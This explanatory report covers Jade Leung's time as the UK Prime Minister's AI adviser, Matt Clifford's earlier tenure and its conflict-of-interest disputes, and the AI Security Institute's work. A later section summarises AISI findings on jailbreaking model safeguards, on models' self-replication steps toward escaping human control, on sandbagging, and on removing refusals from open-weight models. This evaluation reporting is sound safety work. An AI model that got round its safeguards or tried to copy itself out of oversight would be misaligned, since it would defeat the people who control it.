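# Jade Leung as the UK Prime Minister's AI Adviser, 2025–2026

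## The adviser's post before Leung, January to July 2025

Jade Leung is a specialist in AI governance who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before becoming chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The UK government named her AI adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer on 15 August 2025 in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She held both jobs until the end of September 2026. By then, Andy Burnham was prime minister and the Cabinet Office had announced her next roles in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

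Leung took over from Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist who held the post from January to July 2025 under a slightly different title. Clifford's job was to carry out a plan for economic growth that he had written. Leung came from the part of government that studies the risks of AI.

### The AI Security Institute and its change of name

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham moved it to the centre of government. When Leung held both jobs, AISI said on its website that its purpose was to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing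 worth over £1.5 billion.

Much of its work consists of evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Staff run them before and after a company releases a model. They test, for instance, how much a model helps someone mount a cyber attack, or whether it can copy itself and evade attempts to control it. They then brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries. The institute's access to unreleased models depends on its working relations with the AI companies.

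Peter Kyle, the secretary of state in charge of DSIT, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards, and that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. He added that the testing was "not a barrier to market access". *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a government press release issued the same day, said the name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would work with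 the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

It is unclear how much the new name changed, but it probably marked a shift in emphasis and presentation more than a new job. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that other DSIT programmes were already dealing with bias. He had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. His concerns still included harm that models might cause without anyone misusing them. The institute's later website still lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and societal resilience among its subjects.

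Others viewed it less favourably. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for defence and national security, and objected that such models have cyber vulnerabilities. The investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, in *Revealed*, mentioned reports that the aim was to align with the Trump White House's approach to AI. Kyle did not give this reason in the speech or the letter.

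### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Kyle had commissioned Clifford to write a national AI plan within weeks of Labour's election victory in July 2024. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the government published on 13 January, made 50 recommendations in three parts: lay the foundations for AI, spread its use through the economy and public services, and secure a British stake in the most advanced systems. Clifford justified the spending as what he called an asymmetric bet. He argued that Britain would still gain from the infrastructure and trained people if AI progress slowed, while a country without a stake would leave the decisions to others if progress continued.

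He asked the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and small firms, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected the cost to grow by much less, because a pound spent on chips in 2030 would buy about eight times as much computation. Most computing capacity would still be private, and to attract it he proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning approval and quicker access to clean power. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first zone. The data centre there was to start at 100 megawatts with plans to reach 500, provided that a private partner came forward.

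Clifford wanted tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, a scholarship scheme on the scale of the Rhodes, and a headhunting team inside government that could compete with the top AI firms for a few elite researchers. For public services he proposed "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials look for uses of AI, test them cheaply and fast, and roll out the successful ones to other organisations. He put the possible gain from wider adoption across the economy at £400 billion by 2030, a figure from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK.

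Clifford's last and most interventionist recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with power to invest in companies, find them sites and computing power, open valuable public datasets to them and help them bring founders to Britain. In return, the country would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies govern frontier AI. He argued that the market would not fund a British challenger to the leading AI companies, and that the industrial planning of Japan and Singapore in the 1960s was a better model than the free market.

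In the plan, Clifford advised the government to keep funding and enlarging AISI, to expand AISI's grants for research on wider social risks, and to consider basing some of its headhunted researchers there. He also wanted the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He wrote that any such law should preserve the trust AISI had built with the companies, which makes sense because AISI needs their cooperation to see models early.

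His message to existing regulators was mostly about growth. He said government departments should fund regulators' AI expertise and tell them to prioritise safe innovation. He also wanted regulators to run sandboxes, in which firms try out products under relaxed rules, and to report every year on what they had done to help AI-driven growth. If that failed, he suggested considering a central body that could override sector regulators to license pilot products and take on the liability.

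Starmer endorsed the plan at once, and Lynch (2025), in *AI action plan*, reported the government as saying it would take forward all 50 recommendations. The UK government's formal response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is a little more qualified. Ministers agreed with 47 recommendations and partially agreed with two, those for a licensed training dataset of British media and for new visa routes for graduates of leading AI universities. On the last, reform of copyright rules on text and data mining, they said only that they had launched a consultation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *UK Government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan*, noted that the "all 50" claim had left some rights holders worried that ministers had already made up their minds.

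Some of the government's commitments were also weaker than Clifford's proposals. He wanted to require all regulators to report on AI innovation, but the government would only request this of those with significant AI activities. He proposed paying civil servants in AI jobs at least 75% of the private-sector rate, and DSIT agreed to the recommendation without mentioning pay. Ministers went further than he had asked on AISI, however. They promised to consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and said they intended to make the institute a statutory body, with its own basis in law.

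### Clifford's remit and his investments

On the day the plan came out, Starmer gave Matt Clifford, who had written it, the job of carrying it out. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) lists four duties. Clifford was to advise on policies to grow the AI sector and spread adoption, on attracting talent and entrepreneurs, and on strengthening Britain's "sovereign AI capability". He was also to act as an ambassador on AI inside and outside government, including with the leading AI companies. He reported to both Starmer and Kyle, and the post was unpaid.

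None of the four duties concerns safety, although Clifford knew the subject well. He had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and had sat on AISI's advisory board since November 2023. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. The trouble began with his role as co-founder of Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that builds technology start-ups.

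In January 2025 Democracy for Sale revealed, in *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*, that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, while writing the plan. Starmer's business adviser, Varun Chandra, had created the fund. DSIT first told the newsletter that Clifford had left, but the fund's website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said that he had stepped down the previous week, just as the reporters were asking questions. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and given no advice on any AI company.

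Clifford's public register listed direct shareholdings in 43 companies, by Democracy for Sale's count, including the AI firm Faculty. It omitted most of Entrepreneur First's portfolio, including a stake of about 12% in the health technology company Accurx that Entrepreneur First held for Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million from sales to the NHS in four years. Clifford said he had never worked on any NHS policy related to Accurx's business.

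DSIT replied that Clifford had declared all relevant interests to the department "in full", and that he and the permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, had agreed arrangements to deal with conflicts. The newsletter understood that officials had withheld the list of Entrepreneur First's investments as commercially sensitive. In March it obtained the list under freedom of information law. Democracy for Sale reported that the firm had stakes in 449 technology companies, and that Clifford's own holdings brought the total to almost 500. At least eight of the companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group that had lobbied for a copyright exemption for AI developers. Neither DSIT nor Clifford had commented when the story appeared.

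On this evidence, the department was mainly responsible for the failure of disclosure. Clifford had told officials about his interests, and they decided what to make public. They had also been slow to publish. The UK government first published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his listed term as lead reviewer of the plan ended.

The conditions of his appointment were detailed. According to the February 2025 version of the register, the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, he agreed to:

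- make no new investments in AI, computing infrastructure or digital skills, and leave existing holdings in those fields unchanged unless the permanent secretary approved;
- stay out of investment decisions in those fields and out of all public procurement decisions;
- try to sell his shares in Faculty, at no more than their value when he signed;
- give Entrepreneur First no investment advice during the appointment or for ten weeks afterwards, unless the permanent secretary released him early.

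He had sold the Faculty shares by 24 February. But the terms did not require him to give up his stake in Entrepreneur First, so he could still gain if policies he advised on raised the value of its companies. The conditions limited what he could do with his holdings and with what he learned in government, but did little to address the complaint that an AI investor had written the country's AI policy.

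### Departure and the job at Anthropic

Clifford announced his departure in June 2025 and left at the end of July, though accounts of when he left disagree, and Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) gives both months. *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI* (Nugent, 2025) reported the news on 20 June, after Clifford posted on LinkedIn. The same day, *UK prime minister’s national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down* (Hersey, 2025) gave the end of July as his departure date, and *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) later confirmed that he had left then. Clifford said he wanted to spend more time with a family member who was ill. He spoke of a year-long "tour of duty", which must include the months he spent on the plan, since he was adviser for only six and a half months of a term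 due to run until 12 January 2026. In June, The Stack's *UK PM’s AI tsar is stepping down* said there was no obvious successor. The post was vacant for about two weeks before Leung's appointment.

Clifford remained chair of ARIA, and this caused a second dispute about conflicts of interest. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would keep the ARIA chair while serving as managing director for international affairs, leading Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. ARIA was an Anthropic customer. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported Anthropic's assurance that he was not involved in the commercial talks between the two organisations and could not see them.

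Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), called the double role "a clear conflict of interest". She asked about the safeguards for ARIA's independence, the assessment officials had made beforehand, the protection of commercially valuable information, and whether the government would ever judge a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. Three days later, Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Clifford was giving up the chair. Clifford said he did not want his new job to become a distraction, and agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a replacement.

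McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July, and the department's interim permanent secretary had agreed safeguards in August, before the public knew. Under these, ARIA would make no partnership with Anthropic for the remaining weeks and would report to the department every fortnight. McDonald had also asked officials to look at ways to improve how the department handles conflicts of interest. He did not directly answer Onwurah's fourth question.

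Her questions about Clifford concerned ARIA, and she mentioned his time in Downing Street only to identify him. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy made an argument more relevant to the adviser's post. In remarks that The Next Web took from the Guardian, he said that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Clifford had been out of the post for 13 months, and The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of acting improperly.

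## The appointment of August 2025 and how it was received

The UK government announced Leung's appointment on Friday 15 August 2025 in a three-sentence notice. Only the second sentence describes what she would do. The first gives her existing job, and the third covers her reporting line and working time.

### The remit

The government wrote that Leung would help make Britain the leading nation to "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI". The term "transformative AI" comes from research on AI governance, Leung's own field, and means AI powerful enough to change the economy and society on a very large scale. It concerns a more distant future than Clifford's remit, which was to grow the AI industry and get more people to use its products.

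"Impacts" is vaguer and could cover lost jobs, cyber attacks or AI systems that their developers cannot control. The government did not say which it meant. The notice does not use the words "risk" or "safety", although the institute where Leung worked works on both every day. The line under the headline mentions only the benefits.

The second half of the sentence is about growth. Leung was to work closely with Starmer to "harness the technology" as it delivered the "strong foundations and economic growth" central to the Plan for Change, the government's overall programme. Taken literally, this implies that AI will deliver the growth and that the adviser should help it do so. Ministers may well have believed that careful preparation and a bigger AI industry go together, since Kyle had made much the same case for AISI's testing in February. But the remit does not indicate what Leung should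 advise when the two conflict, for instance when a safety rule would deter an investor.

She reported directly to the prime minister and to the science and technology secretary, then Kyle. Clifford had reported to the same two people, but the arrangement probably meant more in Leung's case. She already worked in Kyle's department, but as the institute's chief technology officer she would normally have answered to its director. The second job gave her direct access to both ministers. A reshuffle soon replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall at DSIT and made Kanishka Narayan the minister responsible for AISI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

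The notice also states that Leung would split her time between Number 10 and AISI, but doesn't give proportions. Clifford's commitment was one day a week, according to a DSIT list of appointments in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary questions. When Leung stepped down in September 2026, the Cabinet Office referred to "her full-time roles" as adviser and chief technology officer. Since she divided her time between them, the phrase probably means that the two roles together filled her working week. Neither notice gives a number of days.

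### How the job differed from Clifford's

Clifford's appointment notice was much more specific than Leung's. The UK government gave him four duties and also asked him to bring together a team from Number 10 and DSIT and to work with DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit on the recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Leung's notice mentions no team, no unit and no ambassadorial role with AI companies. It drops "Opportunities" from the title and adds preparation for AI's impacts, which none of Clifford's duties covered.

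The government seems to have widened the job and committed itself to less in writing, which left Starmer free to use his adviser on whatever came up. The choice of Leung, who had spent her career on the governance of AI, slightly supports reading this as a turn from growth towards safety. The text supports that reading less, because it puts the benefits before the impacts and the sentence ends with economic growth.

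The notice does not mention the Action Plan either, but the trade press made the connection. Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reported that the appointment came as the government was moving "from strategy to delivery" on the plan, and listed public computing power and better datasets as an early focus. Both were priorities of the plan, but the government had not publicly assigned them to Leung. Greenberg, in *PM Appoints New AI Advisor*, mentioned the plan as something Clifford had created.

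The omission is weak evidence about what she worked on. The government had little room for detail in three sentences, and the Plan for Change was broad enough to include the Action Plan. Narayan later credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, which Clifford had proposed in the Action Plan, so she evidently had some part in carrying it out. But ministers had publicly made Clifford responsible for delivering the Action Plan, and they did not do the same with Leung.

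### Her career before Downing Street

Leung studied at Auckland, Cambridge and Oxford, as BusinessCloud reported, and held a Rhodes scholarship. She finished her Oxford doctorate in 2019 with a thesis on who will govern artificial intelligence, which drew on the political history of earlier technologies, according to *Jade Leung (engineer)*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry. By then she had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that started at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and she was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. She joined OpenAI in 2021 as an adviser on governance and policy, became its governance lead in June 2022, and left in October 2023 for AISI, where she mainly led the work on evaluations. *Time* magazine named her among the 100 most influential people in AI in 2024. GovAI's profile page, *Jade Leung*, features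 two papers she co-wrote in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* argued for regulating the most capable models and testing them for dangerous abilities, but they don't show what she told Starmer two years later.

### The press reaction

Most outlets repeated the notice and put OpenAI in the headline. Data Centre Review called her a former executive of the company, as did National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. Tech.eu called her a "former OpenAI policy adviser", and UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* (2025) and Markson, in the magazine Civil Service World, used similar words. The emphasis was natural, since far more people have heard of ChatGPT than of AISI. But Leung had left OpenAI almost two years earlier and already worked for the government, so the coverage made her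 promotion by Starmer look like a hire from industry.

A few outlets covered the appointment differently. MLex's *Jade Leung appointed as UK prime minister’s AI adviser* (2025), a same-day summary from a regulatory news service, began with her post at AISI and contrasted her with the "AI venture capitalist" she was replacing. Government Technology's *Jade Leung appointed PM's AI adviser* stayed close to the official wording. BusinessCloud gave AISI and OpenAI equal weight in its first line and gave the most precise dates for her career. TechRound wrote that the government considered her experience valuable for managing both technological progress and its risks, but cited no source for this.

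Two of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the remit. Data Centre Review replaced "impacts" with "risks". AI Magazine (2025) wrote that her task was to make Britain the global leader "in AI governance", a phrase the government had not used. Both are understandable guesses from her CV, but readers who relied on them would have thought the job was more about safety than the official text supports.

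The only outside comment in the fuller reports came from Clifford. UKTN quoted him calling Leung's selection "a superb appointment (and a major upgrade on the last AI adviser…)". He mentioned her experience in "frontier labs, VC and government" and expected her to make the UK "an AI winner". The praise was generous and partly a joke at his own expense, but it is weak evidence of how the field saw her, because he had sat on AISI's advisory board. None of the career summaries includes a job in venture capital, though they leave a gap between GovAI in 2020 and OpenAI in 2021.

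The appointment drew little criticism, perhaps partly because the notice came out in the middle of Parliament's summer recess. The notice also gave critics very little to object to, whereas Clifford had arrived with a 50-point plan and dozens of shareholdings. Data Centre Review, Tech.eu, UKTN, Markson and BusinessCloud quoted no safety organisation, AI company, trade body or civil society group for or against the appointment. Such groups may have commented elsewhere, and their absence from short trade reports does not mean they approved.

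### One person in two jobs

At AISI, Leung was in charge of much of the testing of AI companies' models. As adviser, she served a prime minister who wanted those companies to invest in Britain. Her written remit did not include investment, but Narayan later paid tribute to her part in the Growth Zones, which suggests she was close to that work.

The best argument for combining the jobs is that test results reach the prime minister directly. AISI's findings are technical and easy to exaggerate or play down. Someone who ran the tests can explain what a result means, and how sure the testers are, without a chain of officials summarising it first. Leung can also tell the testers which questions ministers are about to face. The government did not make this argument in its notice. Clifford came closest when he remarked on her experience in AI companies and government, so the argument is mainly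 an inference from how the two jobs fit together.

In the 2025 coverage, the only published comment on the double role was a brief one in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, which noted that AISI was "no longer her sole focus" and described the institute as being in transition. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, had been promoted to run AI policy at DSIT as interim director general. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced him on an interim basis. Ian Hogarth's term as chair also ended that year, on 9 December according to DSIT's list. AISI lost part of its chief technology officer's time in the same months that it changed director, which was a practical disadvantage whether or not the double role created a conflict of interest.

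The worry about independence is more serious but more speculative, and it too is an inference, since none of the reports on the appointment raised it. AISI might, for example, find that a new model's safeguards failed easily just as the model's developer was deciding whether to build a data centre in Britain. The adviser would know about the test and have a reason to want the deal. Even if nothing was suppressed, a gentler summary or a later publication date might matter, and outsiders might suspect one even if the tests had gone ahead as planned. A company unhappy with its results could also complain to the adviser, who would have a say in both the testing and the deal. There is no public evidence that any of this happened.

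The tension also predated her appointment. DSIT was already responsible for both testing AI companies and attracting them, so Kyle had the same conflict at a more senior level. The UK government had considered a version of it in Clifford's case, telling him in the conditions attached to his declared interests that it did not expect his role as AISI's vice-chair to conflict with the adviser's post. (The same document elsewhere lists him as a member of its advisory board.) But Clifford only advised the institute, while Leung led its evaluations, so that judgement does not apply very well to her. A published rule on when she had to step back from a test or a discussion with a company would have helped most, but neither of the official notices about her mentions one.

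### Pay, terms and declared interests

Clifford's basic terms, including the lack of pay, had been public almost from the start. Eight days after his appointment, a DSIT minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that it was a direct appointment and that his interests were on the government's website. Her answer is in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). The published register of his interests was incomplete. The department had also published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), a register for AISI's chair.

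The notice of Leung's appointment does not cover pay, length of term or outside interests, and the government does not appear to have published a register of her interests. She is also missing from two official lists where one might expect to find her.

Leung is absent from DSIT's list of direct ministerial appointments, which the minister Ian Murray gave to Parliament on 18 December 2025, but this does not prove that nobody published her terms. The list gives the time commitments and end dates of several people with AI roles, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report. It still shows Clifford as the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, more than four months after he left, and starts his term a year too early. It also covers only DSIT, and Leung's second job was partly in Number 10. The origin of her notice is uncertain too, because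 Markson attributed it to DSIT, while a copy of the UK government text on the archive site UKPOL names 10 Downing Street. The government also has a separate online portal for direct ministerial appointments, which came up in a question about a Number 10 energy adviser in Parallel Parliament's *Hannah Bronwin* (2026).

The other is the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026), which lists all 159 special advisers in post on 31 March 2026. Special advisers are political appointees who help ministers with work that permanent civil servants cannot do. The list includes Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, with a salary of £150,000 to £154,999. Leung is not listed, so she was not a special adviser on that date. This fits with her staying on after Starmer left office, since special advisers automatically lose their jobs when their minister leaves.

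Leung most likely remained an official at AISI and took on the Downing Street work as an extra duty. That would explain both absences, though neither notice about her confirms it. Like every civil servant, she would then have had to avoid conflicts between her public work and her private interests, and could have met this obligation by declaring those interests privately to her department.

A published register of Leung's interests would still have been useful. AISI tests OpenAI's models, and technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, which some keep after they leave. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Leung had kept a stake in OpenAI, and she may have declared that she had none. The public could look up some of this information for Clifford.

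## Her public statements and work in the role, August 2025 to September 2026

Few of Leung's public statements as adviser are easy to find. The clearest is a three-sentence quotation in the UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. She may have said more in talks, podcasts or social media posts, but she seems to have left most public speaking to ministers. Much of the public information about her work comes from the tributes ministers paid when she stepped down.

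### The statement of December 2025

Leung commented publicly when the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of its findings from two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. She said that no government body had yet published stronger evidence about the pace of frontier AI. "Our job is to cut through speculation with rigorous science," she said. She added that the findings showed AI's extraordinary potential and the importance of independent evaluation that keeps pace with it.

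The government gave both her titles, the Downing Street one first. But "our job" fits the institute much better than the adviser's post, so she was probably speaking mainly as AISI's chief technology officer. That makes her praise for the evidence less impartial, since she had led much of the testing.

The quotation reveals little about her own opinions. The release opened by contrasting evidence with speculation, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the same contrast in his quotation, so a press office may well have drafted both quotations. Leung did not mention jobs or regulation. Her support for independent evaluation comes closest to a policy position, but the government already held it, since it was paying AISI to do that work.

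### What AISI had found

Leung's claim about the speed of progress relies heavily on tests of hacking and programming. AISI grades cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience, less than 9% of the time. Two years later, the best models completed them 50% of the time on average. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

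Models could also complete longer cyber tasks without help. Experts estimated how long a human specialist would need for each task, and AISI then worked out the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. The method came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By this measure, the length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI described eight months as an estimated upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. The government left this out of the press release.

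Models improved similarly at software engineering. In late 2023 the most advanced models completed fewer than 5% of the tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

These are all success rates on separate, well-defined tasks. In a more realistic test, AISI built a mock target network of computers and hid nine short pieces of text in it, each reachable only by exploiting a series of weaknesses. AISI published results for the first three. Models reached the easiest one more often over time, but their success rates on the other two remained low. A model that does well on individual hacking exercises may therefore still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

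On the other hand, the tests may understate what models can do with better tools. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and its access to tools, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the best version needed about 13% of the tokens (the small units of text a model processes) that an ordinary version used. A skilled attacker could presumably make similar improvements.

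In biology and chemistry, AISI gave models more than 280 open-ended questions per subject and compared their answers with those of people who had PhDs or equivalent experience. In biology, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, which works out at about 61% against the experts' average of 38%. In a more practical study, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. The models were weaker at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, because they often failed to put the pieces in the right order.

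The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported mixed findings on safeguards, and the government presented them more favourably than AISI did. In its press release, the government described "huge strides" and a roughly 40-fold increase in the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a way round a model's safety rules that works for many kinds of harmful request. AISI based that figure on two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. AISI saw much less progress in other areas, and some very recent models were still vulnerable to basic, publicly available attacks. The government did acknowledge that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies, but it did not mention in the press release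 that the 40-fold figure compared only two systems on one subject.

AISI also tested some of the skills a model would need to escape human control. It used 11 simplified tests of self-replication, which covered steps such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models still did poorly on the later steps, such as keeping a copy of themselves running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted, or deliberately do badly in a test.

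### The limits of the findings

AISI wrote that its report "should not be read as a forecast", and that its tests do not capture everything that determines a model's effect on the world. The UK government added that the report did not assess current real-world risks and was not meant to recommend policy. Leung's endorsement of the report is therefore limited evidence of what she advised the prime minister, because a minister could accept every number in it and still favour either strict regulation or none.

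AISI looked ahead in one passage, saying it was plausible that the trend would lead within years to artificial general intelligence (usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work) or to "otherwise transformative AI". Leung's remit was to prepare Britain for the impacts of transformative AI, so this passage was probably the most relevant to her Downing Street job. Neither she nor the ministers mentioned it in the press release.

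AISI also did not name the models behind most of its figures, because it wanted to describe general trends rather than rank developers. That probably helps its relations with the companies, but it means the public cannot use the results to compare them or to tell which company's safeguards failed in ten minutes.

The report covers models released up to October 2025, two months after Leung became adviser, so its figures are now well out of date. In a later comparison of hacking skills, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove the refusals trained into it, and the developer cannot restore them in that copy. A shorter gap gives defenders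 less time to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model.

### Other appearances

Leung's best-documented act as adviser was judging a two-day hackathon in September 2025, which Number 10's data science team organised at Imperial College London. According to the Imperial Policy Forum's *Prime Minister’s AI Advisor and Parliamentary Secretary for the Cabinet Office attend* (2025), more than 150 technologists, researchers and civil servants worked in teams on public problems such as missed GP appointments and gaps in early education. It was the first Number 10 hackathon to accept registrations from the public. Leung and Josh Simons, a Cabinet Office minister, judged the six shortlisted teams.

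Three teams particularly impressed them and won the chance to present their work to a wider group in Number 10. One had built a chatbot and internet phone tool to sort primary care patients by need. Another had built a dashboard of local data on social cohesion for national decision-makers, and the third a platform that sets out the rules a housebuilder must follow. The Imperial Policy Forum did not quote Leung or report whether the government later used any of the projects.

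The hackathon was much closer to the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach in Clifford's plan than to testing dangerous models. One afternoon of judging shows that Leung's Downing Street work included the use of AI in public services, but not how she divided her time.

Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in the September 2025 reshuffle, within weeks of Leung's appointment. Narayan became a minister in the department on 7 September, according to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Kendall and Narayan then did much of the government's public speaking on AI. In a speech at the Science Museum in June 2026, Kendall called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and said that winning on AI meant seizing its opportunities and dealing with its risks (Kendall 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). This resembles Leung's remit, but ministers were already combining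 opportunities and risks before her appointment, so it is not evidence of her influence.

Ministers also represented Britain at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. MLex's *UK to promote AI for growth, public services at Indian summit* (2026) named David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Narayan as the delegation's leaders. Their announcements were more about development than safety. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* describes a £58 million programme that included support for AI in 40 African languages and a computing hub at the University of Cape Town. Leung does not appear to have had a public role at the summit.

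She does not seem to have given evidence to Parliament as adviser either. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights held hearings on AI, it questioned Google, Microsoft and Meta, then heard from Narayan for the government. This was normal, since ministers answer to Parliament for policy and officials usually appear on their behalf.

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had not confirmed the request until that week, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. He wrote to Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, and did not mention Leung. There is no reason to blame her for the delay, but the MPs had called AISI's evidence central to their inquiry and were still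 waiting for it near the end of her time in both jobs.

Her low profile fits her remit, which, unlike Clifford's, did not include being an ambassador on AI. She was probably still a civil servant, in which case she would also have been expected to leave public arguments about policy to ministers.

### The work ministers credited to her

When Leung stepped down in September 2026, Narayan thanked her for building up AISI, establishing AI Growth Zones and securing an AI agreement with Ukraine. Her work at AISI is the easiest to confirm, but she did much of it before taking the Downing Street job. AISI began the testing behind the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in November 2023, 21 months before she became adviser.

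AI Growth Zones were Clifford's idea, and the government had chosen Culham as the first site seven months before Leung's appointment. Narayan credited her with zones "across the UK", so he may have meant that she helped to set up later ones or get existing ones moving. A prime minister's adviser can help with such work by pressing departments to settle their differences. But Narayan did not say which zones she had worked on or what she had done for them.

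### The agreement with Ukraine

The agreement is much better documented than Leung's part in it. Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed it in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, about five weeks before she left the adviser's post. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, Britain became the first foreign partner to access Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform that holds battlefield data for training AI models. In return, Ukraine would be able to draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies.

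The data comes from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. It contains five million frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and targets in the air, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry (Kyiv Independent, *UK gains access to Ukraine's AI battlefield data*, 2026). The ministry also said that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). British companies would find it very hard to collect similar data in peacetime. Ukraine's own defence companies had gained access only that summer.

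Some pilot projects had already begun, and the government named the British start-ups Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral as partners. One project combined Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. It was about to start at a British defence site, where the government wanted to guard against protesters as well as hostile actors gathering intelligence. In another, Britain and Ukraine would explore low-power chips for drones and robots.

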